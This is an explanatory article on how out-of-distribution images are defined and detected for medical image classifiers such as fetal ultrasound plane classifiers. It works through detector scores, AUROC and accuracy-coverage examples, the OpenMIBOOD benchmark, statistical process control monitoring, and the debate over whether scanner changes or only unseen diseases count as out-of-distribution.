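# Defining out-of-distribution images in medical AI: how the definition and the classification task affect safe deployment

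## What it means for a medical image to be out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a model's training data. A medical image classifier gives every image a label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels is right, and often does so with high confidence. As a safeguard, a detector running alongside the classifier can hold such images back for a clinician to review. Which images it should hold back depends on how "unlike the training data" is defined, and researchers disagree on the definition.

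Take a classifier for fetal ultrasound. During a pregnancy scan the operator moves a probe until the screen shows one of a small set of standard cross-sections, called planes, and then takes measurements from it. Finding the right plane is, according to the review *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), among the most operator-dependent steps in obstetric imaging, so software that names the plane is useful. Suppose the classifier knows four planes: abdomen, brain, femur and thorax. Four images arrive:

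- a thorax from the same model of scanner that supplied the training images;
- a thorax from a cheaper scanner, grainier and with less contrast;
- a sharp image, from the familiar scanner, of the mother's cervix;
- an ordinary-looking femur, again from the familiar scanner, which the classifier labels "abdomen".

These situations are common in practice. Burgos-Artizzu, Coronado-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of deep convolutional neural networks for automatic classification*, gathered routine screening images from two Spanish hospitals. *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (2026) reports that 13.1% of the 12,400 images show the maternal cervix and another 33.9% are labelled "other", so nearly half show none of the four fetal planes. Cheaper scanners are the norm in the low-resource clinics that Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues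 (2023) studied in five African countries, in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*. Classifiers also make mistakes under good conditions. The best plane classifiers exceed an accuracy of about 0.95 on curated benchmarks, but an accuracy of 0.95 still means one wrong label in twenty.

The detector should not flag the familiar thorax. Almost everyone would flag the cervix, because the classifier has no correct answer to give. The grainy thorax is a harder case. The classifier may well label it correctly, in which case the flag wastes a clinician's time, but perhaps nobody checked the classifier's accuracy on that scanner before the clinic began to rely on it. The femur image looks familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar images should let it pass, and the clinic gets a wrong label. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin,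 Delmas and colleagues (2022) call any input that a particular model gets wrong out-of-model-scope, whatever the input's source.

### Changes in the image and changes in the label

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the kind of data on which the developers trained and validated the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines new data as ID when the joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how often each image X occurs with each correct label Y, is the same in use as in training. Since P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), the distribution can differ in the mix of images, P(X), or in the relation between an image and its label, P(Y|X).

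Covariate shift is a change in the images alone:

P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X).

An image can be out-of-distribution even when its correct label is still one the classifier can assign. For example, a grainy image of a thorax should still be labelled as a thorax. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) identifies differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the usual causes of this kind of shift in medical imaging.

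Semantic shift occurs when a model receives images, such as those of the cervix, whose correct label is not among the known classes. Its formal definitions are inconsistent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in the label distribution, P_train(Y) ≠ P_test(Y), and add that P(X) then changes too. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, also define it as a change in P(Y|X), but with P(X) roughly constant. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes semantic shift as a change over time in the distribution of labels, but distinguishes it from "label shift". The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) classifies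 new classes as feature shift, another name for covariate shift.

Taken literally, some of these formulas are too broad and others too narrow. Defining OOD by a change in P(Y) is too broad, because P(Y) also changes when the known planes appear in new proportions. Among images of the four planes, for example, brains make up about 47% in the Spanish collection and 28% in an African collection of 450 images, even though no new plane has appeared. Requiring P(X) to stay roughly constant is too narrow and fits the cervix poorly, since a cervix looks little like a fetal thorax. The workable definition is the one that Yang and colleagues and Anthony and colleagues both use to build their test sets, which requires OOD images to have labels that do not occur in training.

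Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on the classifier's list of labels. A second network could classify the same ultrasound images by scanner instead of by plane. For this network, the cervix is a covariate shift, because it was imaged on a familiar scanner that is one of the labels, and the thorax from the unknown scanner is a semantic shift.

Terms that describe only the image are therefore useful. An image-quality shift changes how the image looks (scanner, resolution, blur, noise, artefacts) while the anatomy stays the same. An anatomical shift changes what the image shows, for example by including a view, organ or structure absent from training. For a plane classifier, these largely coincide with covariate and semantic shift, but for other tasks they can differ. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) treat a new viewing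 direction in chest X-rays, which is an anatomical shift, as covariate shift because it doesn't change the disease label. They also define a third type, contextual shift, for images of the wrong body region or from the wrong kind of machine, on which any prediction would be meaningless.

The primary classifier is the model whose predictions the clinic uses. In the imaginary scanner network, this is the model that names planes. The base task is the classification task on which the model behind the detector was trained. Developers normally build the detector on the primary classifier, so the base task here would also be plane naming, but they can use a model trained on a different task. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compared four base tasks for fetal ultrasound.

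None of these definitions specifies how much image quality must change before an image counts as OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of a standard benchmark in steps, and a network's accuracy fall from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At the 80% step, the network still classifies most photographs correctly, and it is unclear whether they are OOD. Brightness varies continuously, so it lacks the fairly sharp boundary that a new class has. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can set an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector, so they define OOD separately for each experiment. Researchers therefore have to write down an ID-OOD criterion, a rule that sorts images into the two groups, before they can measure how good a detector is.

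### How a detector reaches its verdict

Most detectors compute a single uncertainty score u(x) for an image x and flag the image if u(x) exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t catches more OOD images but raises more false alarms. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is high for familiar images; flipping its sign turns it into an uncertainty score. The detectors differ mainly in how they compute u(x).

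The out-of-distribution score that takes the least computation comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of a network produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest probability as the score, with lower values marking more suspect images. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses all the probabilities and is higher when they are more evenly spread. For four planes, it is about 0.17 when the output is 97% for one plane and 1% for each of the others, and about 1.28 when the output is 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The absolute value of a softmax probability is a poor guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability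 was 91%. But a detector needs only the ranking, and misclassified or out-of-distribution inputs tend to rank below correctly classified ones.

Another family works one step earlier, on the long list of numbers that the network computes just before its output. This list is the feature vector f(x), and images that the network treats alike have similar ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

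u(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by the spread of the training data. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. An image 2 units from the class mean in the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. The same distance in the second feature scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because training images rarely lie that far from the mean in that feature. Density methods similarly estimate how densely the training images are clustered around f(x).

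*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates. An ensemble combines several networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives 95% for brain and another gives 95% for thorax, both predictions are confident, but their average is split between the two classes and has high entropy. Monte Carlo dropout gets a comparable spread from a single network by running it several times, each time with a different random part of its activations switched off. Other networks have an extra output that learns to predict the classifier's loss or its chance of being wrong.

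These scores are all proxies for whether an image comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that entropy measures doubt about which known label to assign, while feature distance measures how unusual the learned features are. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Hong and colleagues note the opposite error, in which an ordinary ID image can score high because two classes overlap.

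### Six images and two yardsticks

A detector's quality is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to three ID images and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to three OOD images. The OOD images at 0.5 and 0.9 score higher than all three ID images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. The OOD image therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

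Scores can differ widely on this measure. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) reports that the largest softmax probability distinguished lung-cancer slides from a collection of pancreatic-cancer slides with an AUROC of 0.81, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.91 on the same slides. This result does not establish a general ranking. Across the medical studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed, the Mahalanobis distance tended to detect images of the wrong body part or modality well but new diseases poorly.

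AUROC takes no account of whether the classifier was right. For that there is abstained prediction: the model withholds its answer on the images with the highest scores, and the evaluation counts only the rest. Coverage is the share of images on which it still answers. Let the classifier be wrong on two of the six images, the ID image scored 0.4 and the OOD image scored 0.9. (The OOD images here differ in quality only, so a correct label exists for each.) Letting images through from the lowest score upwards gives:

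| Images answered | Score of the last one let through | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 17% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 83% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 100% | 67% |

The last column averages about 0.87, which is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) uses this measure in its benchmark, whose conventions Wong and colleagues follow.

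Conventions for computing that average vary. *CUSP* (2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines and stops at the last remaining image, which gives 0.73 on these six images. Under that rule, even a perfect classifier would score only 5/6. The gap nearly disappears with thousands of images, but on small test sets two AUACs are comparable only if they are computed with the same formula.

An AUAC also depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the classifier. With four right answers out of six, a random ordering would average 0.67 and the best possible ordering, with both errors at the top, would give 0.91. An AUAC of 0.87 is therefore good for this classifier but would be bad for one that is right 95% of the time. Mucsányi and colleagues found that two methods were clearly the best at ranking wrong answers above right ones on a large photograph benchmark, but lost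 this advantage on AUAC because their classifiers were less accurate.

With a threshold of 0.35, the detector holds back the images scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Under the ID-OOD criterion, the image at 0.4 is a false alarm. If the criterion is instead whether the classifier would have mislabelled the image, the detector is right to hold back the image at 0.4, and the false alarm is the image at 0.5, which the classifier would have labelled correctly. If the scores stay the same but the classifier's two errors are on the images scored 0.1 and 0.2, the AUROC is still 8/9. However, accuracy at the six levels of coverage becomes 0, 0, 33, 50, 60 and 67%, and the AUAC drops from 0.87 to 0.35.

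## The view that any change of source or image quality counts

The broadest definition counts an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its source or quality differs from that of the training images. A grainy chest image from an unknown scanner is therefore OOD even if the classifier labels it correctly. The argument for this definition is that, when developers release a model, they have measured its accuracy only on images like the training images. A clinic with a different scanner can only guess how accurate the model will be, so the change itself is worth detecting.

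More varied training images would make the guess safer, but medical training sets are often small, and privacy rules prevent many collections from being shared. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that when these limits prevent developers from making a model robust, detecting shifted images can help more than further work on generalisation.

Hospitals also keep changing their equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered most of the machines in the UK breast screening programme (498) and found a range of processing software, settings and radiation doses. The audit team warns that the images used to develop an AI product are probably older than the machines it will work with, but did not measure any effect on AI. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined how AI models performed after a software update to ultrasound machines that measure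 the stiffness of breast tumours. Some models still worked well and others generalised poorly.

In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women. The system recommended further tests for 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. These were different women, so the machines may not explain the whole gap. The team then ran the system silently in two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. Within about two weeks it was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as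 well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

In pathology, researchers can rule out differences between patients by scanning the same glass slide on different scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes such a controlled comparison, in which the models' probabilities shifted from scanner to scanner even when their ranking of cases was largely stable. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that a fixed threshold therefore catches a different share of the disease on each scanner.

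Errors can also take a long time to discover, whereas a change of scanner is visible in the inputs on the first day. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had a cancer that the first screen missed. Because correct labels may not be available soon after deployment, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring the inputs and predictions in the meantime.

### Testing detectors on shifted images

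Some benchmarks built from everyday photographs merge shifted images with the ID images and test whether a detector can tell both from new classes, so flagging a familiar object in an unfamiliar style counts as a mistake. Gutbrod and colleagues reject this merger for medicine. They argue that it mixes generalisation with detection, and that in a hospital the difference between familiar and shifted images may be the one that matters. They therefore measure how well each detector separates shifted images from ID images, although they still use the photograph benchmarks' term for the shifted images, "covariate-shifted in-distribution".

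OpenMIBOOD contains 14 datasets in three groups, each built around a classifier that the team trained. Near-OOD images resemble the ID images in content or style, while far-OOD images come from an unrelated part of medicine.

| Group | What the classifier decides | ID images | Shifted images with the same labels | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG (histology) | Dividing cell, lookalike or neither | One tumour type, one scanner | Same tumour type, two other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs, most with a new scanner or stain | Cervical and breast cell samples with other stains |
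| PhaKIR (surgical video) | Which of six instruments is visible, if any | Clear frames from gallbladder removals | Frames with medium or heavy smoke | Unfamiliar instruments in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney surgery | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3 (brain MRI) | Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition | Scans of one MRI type (T1-weighted) | A second MRI type (T2-weighted); a withheld scanner | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

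Gutbrod and colleagues applied 24 post-hoc methods, which score images using a trained classifier without retraining it. They ranked the methods by AUROC on near-OOD images, averaged over the three groups. MDSEns ranked first, with 0.961. It computes a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from several depths of the network. ViM came second, with 0.807. It combines the classifier's class scores with a measure of how far an image's features lie from the directions in which training images usually vary. The largest softmax probability reached 0.532, barely better than guessing.

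Softmax confidence failed partly because the classifiers sometimes assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. When the surgical classifier predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments operating on pigs. Methods based on the feature vector did better on the medical images, while methods based on the output did better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A detector chosen for its results on everyday photographs may therefore work poorly in the clinic.

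Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the winning figure is potentially misleading. The histology slides fall into numbered domains by tumour type, with letters for different scanners or laboratories. In domain 5, the tumour type is new, but the scanner, institution and staining are familiar. MDSEns separated these images from the ID images with an AUROC of only 0.715. It reached 0.990 in domain 6a, where the tumour type, species, scanner and institution all differ.

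That comparison alone is not decisive, because domain 6a also differs more in biology. The per-dataset results in the *OpenMIBOOD* supplement are more convincing. MDSEns scored 0.738 on domain 7, which is another new tumour type on the familiar scanner. It scored 0.986 and 0.998 on the two domains that keep the familiar tumour type but change the scanner, and above 0.98 on all seven domains with a new scanner or stain. On these slides, MDSEns detects image-quality shift very well and anatomical shift only moderately. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the network's early layers, which respond to basic features such as edges and colours and which only MDSEns uses. A new scanner or stain changes those features across the whole image.

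This is a strength for anyone who wants to detect every change of source. But if a hospital is worried about unfamiliar tumours, the average of 0.961 is far too optimistic, because most of the histology images used to calculate it also differ from the training images in scanner or stain.

MDSEns also has a practical weakness, because it needs example OOD images to set its layer weights. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the weights depend heavily on which examples the developer supplies. The weights favoured the early layers for histology shifts, the middle layers for surgical shifts and the late layers for photographs. On ImageNet, the score for MDSEns fell to 0.544. Their own detector, PRISM, also combines several layers but learns only from ID images. It averaged 0.949 across the near- and far-OOD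 images of OpenMIBOOD, compared with 0.984 for MDSEns, so a detector can achieve most of this performance without knowing the shift in advance.

Most of the other 23 methods barely detected the new scanners in the histology group. ViM scored 0.590 and 0.605 on them, and softmax confidence scored 0.517 and 0.550. But the images contained enough information to detect the scanner change. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) used features from a general-purpose image network with no medical tuning. Their method detected it with an AUROC of 0.934, and a version of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 0.926, compared with 0.586 for the Mahalanobis distance on the last-layer features of OpenMIBOOD's own classifier. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) shows that most large networks trained on pathology slides also retain this information, since their features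 group slides by scanner instead of by specimen.

### Smoke in the operating theatre

When surgeons seal tissue with heat, smoke drifts across the camera. OpenMIBOOD grades the smoke as medium if the instrument is still clearly distinguishable and heavy if it is not. Both grades are image-quality shifts. MDSEns detected heavy smoke with an AUROC of 0.844 but scored 0.457 on medium smoke. ViM scored 0.811 on heavy smoke and 0.636 on medium smoke, and softmax confidence scored 0.403 and 0.238. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the smoky frames mostly received lower uncertainty scores than the clear ones.

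Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier's task. Medium smoke often appears in parts of the image without an instrument, and a map of which pixels influenced the answer shows that the classifier relies mainly on the regions with instruments, so the smoke has little effect on its features. They suggest that smoke would probably affect the features more if the task were to name organs, since it could obscure the organs, but they did not train such a classifier.

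The way they divided the videos may also have contributed. The clear test frames come from an operation that was not used in training, while the smoky test frames come from that operation and the four that supplied the training images. A smoky frame from one of those four could easily resemble the training images more than a clear frame from the new operation does. This would help to explain values as low as 0.238, which an inability to detect smoke would not produce on its own.

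Someone who judges detectors by their effect on the instrument classifier could accept the failure to flag medium smoke, since the instrument is still clearly visible. Under the broad criterion, it is still a miss. The same detector can therefore fail this test and still be adequate for protecting one classifier.

### From single images to a stream

A change of source can also leave every individual image looking ordinary. Suppose that a tenth of the fetal ultrasound training images were grainy, and that the classifier is right on 96% of clear images and 80% of grainy ones. Validation on the same mix would give an accuracy of 94.4%. At a clinic whose only scanner produces grainy images, accuracy would be 80%, even though each image resembles some of the training images. A detector that examines one image at a time cannot find this change in the proportion of grainy images, so someone has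 to compare groups of images.

One way to do so comes from factories, where statistical process control separates the normal variation of a production line from a change with a particular cause. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, adapted it to medical images. The procedure of Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, runs as follows:

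1. Choose images that represent the intended use, and train a network that turns each image into a feature vector.
2. Average these vectors to get a reference vector. Measure how close each training image is to it, for example by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these similarities.
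4. Flag a new image if its similarity lies outside the range from μ − 3σ to μ + 3σ.
5. To monitor the stream, average the similarities of each day's images and follow the daily averages on a control chart.

The simplest control chart uses the same three-sigma limits for the daily average. It tends to miss small changes, because a few odd images disappear in the average of a hundred. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations over time instead. For a falling similarity, the running total after day i is

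S_i = min(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ + k),

where x_i is the day's average and k is an allowance, often σ/2, that absorbs normal variation. The chart raises an alarm when the total falls below −h, with h commonly set to 4σ. A second total tracks rises in the same way. Let μ be 0.90 and σ be 0.02, so that k is 0.01 and h is 0.08, and let the daily average drop to 0.87 and stay there. The three-sigma limit is 0.84, so the simple chart never reacts. The running total falls by 0.02 a day and passes −0.08 on the fifth day.

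Zamzmi and colleagues tested the charts on simulated streams of 100 images a day for 60 days. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were OOD. In the second month of the CT simulation, slices from the wrong viewing angle rose to 3–5% of the stream, and CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The three-sigma chart flagged day 34, but most of the later days stayed within its limits. When other kinds of image rose to 2–4% of a stream of chest X-rays, CUSUM detected the change on the first day. It also quickly detected children's X-rays in a stream of adult ones, though it had raised some false alarms before the change.

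The three-sigma rule worked better on individual images. It caught 98% of the images that were not chest X-rays and passed 99% of the chest X-rays. When the images to catch were children's X-rays, both figures were about 85%. The subtlest test was to distinguish a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from an American one, and the rule flagged 85% of the Spanish images and passed 83% of the American ones. The CT results, 98% caught and 88% passed, are somewhat inflated because the network had been trained on labelled examples of the wrong viewing angles. For the X-rays, it had been trained only to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones.

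These alarms do not show which difference triggered them. The American and Spanish collections differ in patients and hospitals as well as machines, and Zamzmi and colleagues caution that even the alarm over children's X-rays might be due to the site or the imaging technique rather than age.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied the harder case in which no single image is atypical. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from a Californian screening programme for diabetic eye disease, and simulated a shift by drawing the "deployment" images from a single subgroup, such as images of only adequate quality or images from patients with a second eye disease. A classifier trained on the full mix detected between 50 and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so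 a change in the mix of patients could greatly affect how many such cases it detects.

Their most successful test trains a second network to tell validation images from deployment images, without needing diagnoses for either. If the network does better than chance on images held back from its training, the two groups differ. With 1,000 images from each group, half for training and half for testing, this test detected the shifts in image quality and in second eye diseases every time. It needed only 150 images from each group to detect an ordinary OOD shift, to photographs too poor to interpret. A weaker alternative compares the distributions of the diagnostic model's outputs on the two groups. It needs no deployment images for training, but it is more likely to miss shifts that don't change those outputs.

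### How much change is too much

The main objection to the broad criterion is that no two sets of images are identical. *MID* (2026) proposes a distance between collections of scans with outlined organs. Two parts of the same CT collection, made under the same protocol, were 0.011 apart, while the distance to a set of MRI scans of the same body part was 0.278. Taken literally, "any change" would include even the 0.011 difference, so the criterion needs a tolerance.

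Statistical tests do not establish how large a change must be to count as OOD, because with enough images they can detect differences of no practical importance. With 30,000 training images, the test Koch and colleagues used detected a switch to only female patients in 79% of trials, although human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Benchmarks also differ in which changes they count as OOD. *CURE-OOD* (2026) separates ID from OOD images by acquisition settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current. *MARVEL* (2026) counts skin images of similar cancers from a different device as near-OOD, whereas OpenMIBOOD would call them covariate-shifted in-distribution.

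A detectable shift may also do little harm. The retinal classifier of Koch and colleagues assigned the correct disease grade, out of five, to 87% of all images and 84% of those of adequate quality. On the simpler decision of whether to refer the patient, its accuracy was 94% and 92%, and it found 66% of the cases needing referral in both groups. The shift that their test detected every time thus lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. A system that refused every image from the lower-quality clinic would have discarded far more correct answers than incorrect ones.

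Defenders of the broad criterion can reply that an alarm need not lead to a refusal. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a hospital should respond to an alarm by looking for the root cause and then deciding whether any correction is necessary. Koch and colleagues describe a similar procedure for manufacturers under European Union law, which requires them to monitor their devices after sale. The manufacturer investigates whether the patients or the technology have changed, reassesses the benefits and risks, and acts only if the shift matters. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the public database of device incidents in the United States has no place to report a covariate shift, because it is not an "adverse event".

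The London mammography trial shows that this can work. A new threshold brought the recall rates down to 6.7% and 10%, and nobody had to exclude a scanner or a group of women. But the team discovered the problem from the recall rate, a property of the system's output, and did not need an OOD detector. Even the recall rate was noisy, because the women attending varied considerably from week to week.

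This reply works for a monitor that watches a stream of images, but not for a detector that decides image by image whether to withhold the classifier's answer. At the error rate Zamzmi and colleagues measured when the X-ray collection changed, such a detector would withhold answers for about one in six images from the familiar source and most images from the new one, including those the classifier would have read correctly.

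## The view that only unfamiliar anatomy or disease counts

Under a narrower definition, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) only if its correct label is missing from the classifier's list. The main argument for this definition is that developers want a classifier to read images correctly even when they come from a scanner that supplied none of its training data. If a detector flags an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly, the clinic loses a correct answer. More varied training images can teach a fetal plane classifier to recognise a grainy thorax, but they can't help it classify an image of the cervix, because none of its four labels is correct.

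Most research on everyday photographs takes this view. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution (ID) "since the classifier should be able to classify them". According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), an earlier method called Generalized ODIN introduced covariate shift to OOD detection in 2020, and its evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. Other researchers later objected that a model should generalise to such images, since generalisation is the primary goal of machine learning.

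In their survey, Yang and colleagues define OOD by the label for most tasks, but they make an exception for medicine. Their alternative definition covers samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A plane classifier, for example, cannot generalise to the cervix. It may well generalise to a new scanner, but the people responsible for it may not want to rely on that. Yang and colleagues give medical image classification as an example of this reluctance. Because the risks are high, they expect medical models to be very conservative and to answer only on samples from exactly the training distribution.

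### Full-spectrum evaluation

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022), written by three of the survey's four authors, treats medical images differently from the survey. It proposes counting covariate-shifted images as in-distribution in every test, the practice that Gutbrod and colleagues later rejected for medicine.

Yang, Zhou and Liu showed why this matters with a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. From the network's first layer, they computed a score that reflects an image's style, such as its contrast and texture, but contains little information about which digit it shows. On the usual test, which has no shifted images, this score separated the digits from every set of OOD images with an AUROC above 0.99. A detector can therefore pass the usual test using little information about what the images show. When they added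 house numbers and scanned postal digits to the ID side, the AUROC for detecting letters with the largest softmax probability fell from 0.89 to 0.33. The letters resemble MNIST in style, so they mostly received lower uncertainty scores than digits in an unfamiliar style.

Their own score, SEM, tries to subtract the style. It assumes that an image's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a non-semantic part x_n that vary independently, so that p(x) = p(x_s)p(x_n) and

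log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

SEM estimates p(x) from the network's last features and p(x_n) from the means and standard deviations in its first layer, then subtracts log p(x_n) from log p(x). Suppose a familiar thorax image has log p(x) = −3 and log p(x_n) = −1, a difference of −2. A grainy thorax image might have −12 and −10, which also differ by −2 because the unusual style lowers both terms equally. A cervix image from the familiar scanner might have −12 and −1, and the difference of −11 marks it as OOD. The independence assumption is doubtful in a hospital, where the sickest patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so disease and image style vary together.

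For their medical test, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network on 4,944 chest X-rays from a Spanish image bank to recognise COVID-19. They counted X-rays from two other sources as ID, since a diagnostic system "needs to be robust" to a change of hospital or machine. X-rays of bones and CT scans of COVID-19 patients served as near-OOD images. The largest softmax probability detected these with an average AUROC of 0.22, compared with 0.97 for SEM. However, SEM scored only 0.53 on a set of everyday photographs. None of the OOD images was an X-ray of an unfamiliar lung disease, so the test does not show whether SEM could detect one.

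Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, applied full-spectrum evaluation to ImageNet. They point out that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and warn that a detector that flags it harms generalisation, because the classifier usually withholds its answer on flagged images. For most methods, the AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than 10% once shifted images counted as ID. With the largest softmax probability as the score, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

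The same experiments also show a weakness in the argument. The classifier labelled 76% of the ordinary ID images correctly, but only 54% once the shifted images were included. A detector that met the full-spectrum standard perfectly would let all of these images through, and the classifier would mislabel nearly half of them. Developers aim to build a classifier that copes with changes in appearance, but a clinic cannot assume that they have succeeded.

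### Detecting diseases that were absent from training

If only new classes count, a medical detector has to recognise diseases that its classifier has never been trained on. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested this early on. They divided OOD images into three categories:

- unrelated inputs, such as a photograph or a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier;
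- incorrectly prepared inputs, such as a blurry image, a wrong view or a change in acquisition protocol;
- inputs that selection bias kept out of the training data, such as an image of an unseen disease.

Cao and colleagues ran four evaluations, with classifiers for frontal chest X-rays, lateral (side-view) chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of lymph nodes. Each chest classifier learned ten findings, and four others, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and lung masses, served as unseen diseases. The detectors had some help, because the researchers used one of the four unseen diseases to set them up and tested them on the other three. Each test contained equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

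Many methods detected unrelated and incorrectly prepared images adequately in the chest and retina evaluations. On unseen diseases, no method was significantly better than guessing across all the repeated trials in either chest X-ray evaluation. This is partly because the unseen diseases in both evaluations came from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector could not use differences between hospitals as a clue. By contrast, the wrong views sent to the frontal classifier came from a Spanish collection, while its ID images came from an American one. This difference in source does not fully explain why methods could detect wrong views, because many also did so for the lateral classifier, whose ID images and wrong views both came from the Spanish collection.

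A chest X-ray can also show a finding the classifier was trained to recognize alongside one it wasn't. If a patient has both fluid around the lung and a mass, and the classifier was trained only on fluid, the answer "fluid" is correct but dangerously incomplete. The semantic definition works best when each image has exactly one label.

Later results are better, though they come from other organs and use other measures. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, describe work at Google on photographs of skin conditions. Rare conditions are a practical problem in this field because hundreds of them together made up around 20% of cases in an earlier study. The team treated 26 conditions with at least 100 images each as known and 199 rarer ones as outliers. They trained the network on 68 of the rare conditions and tested it on 65 others. The network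 learned to name each condition and also to tell common from rare, and its uncertainty score was the total probability it gave to the rare ones. This reached an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.756 for a simpler network that put all rare conditions into a single "reject" class. When an image of a rare condition was paired with one of a common condition, the rare one received the higher score about four times in five, even though the network had been trained on other rare conditions.

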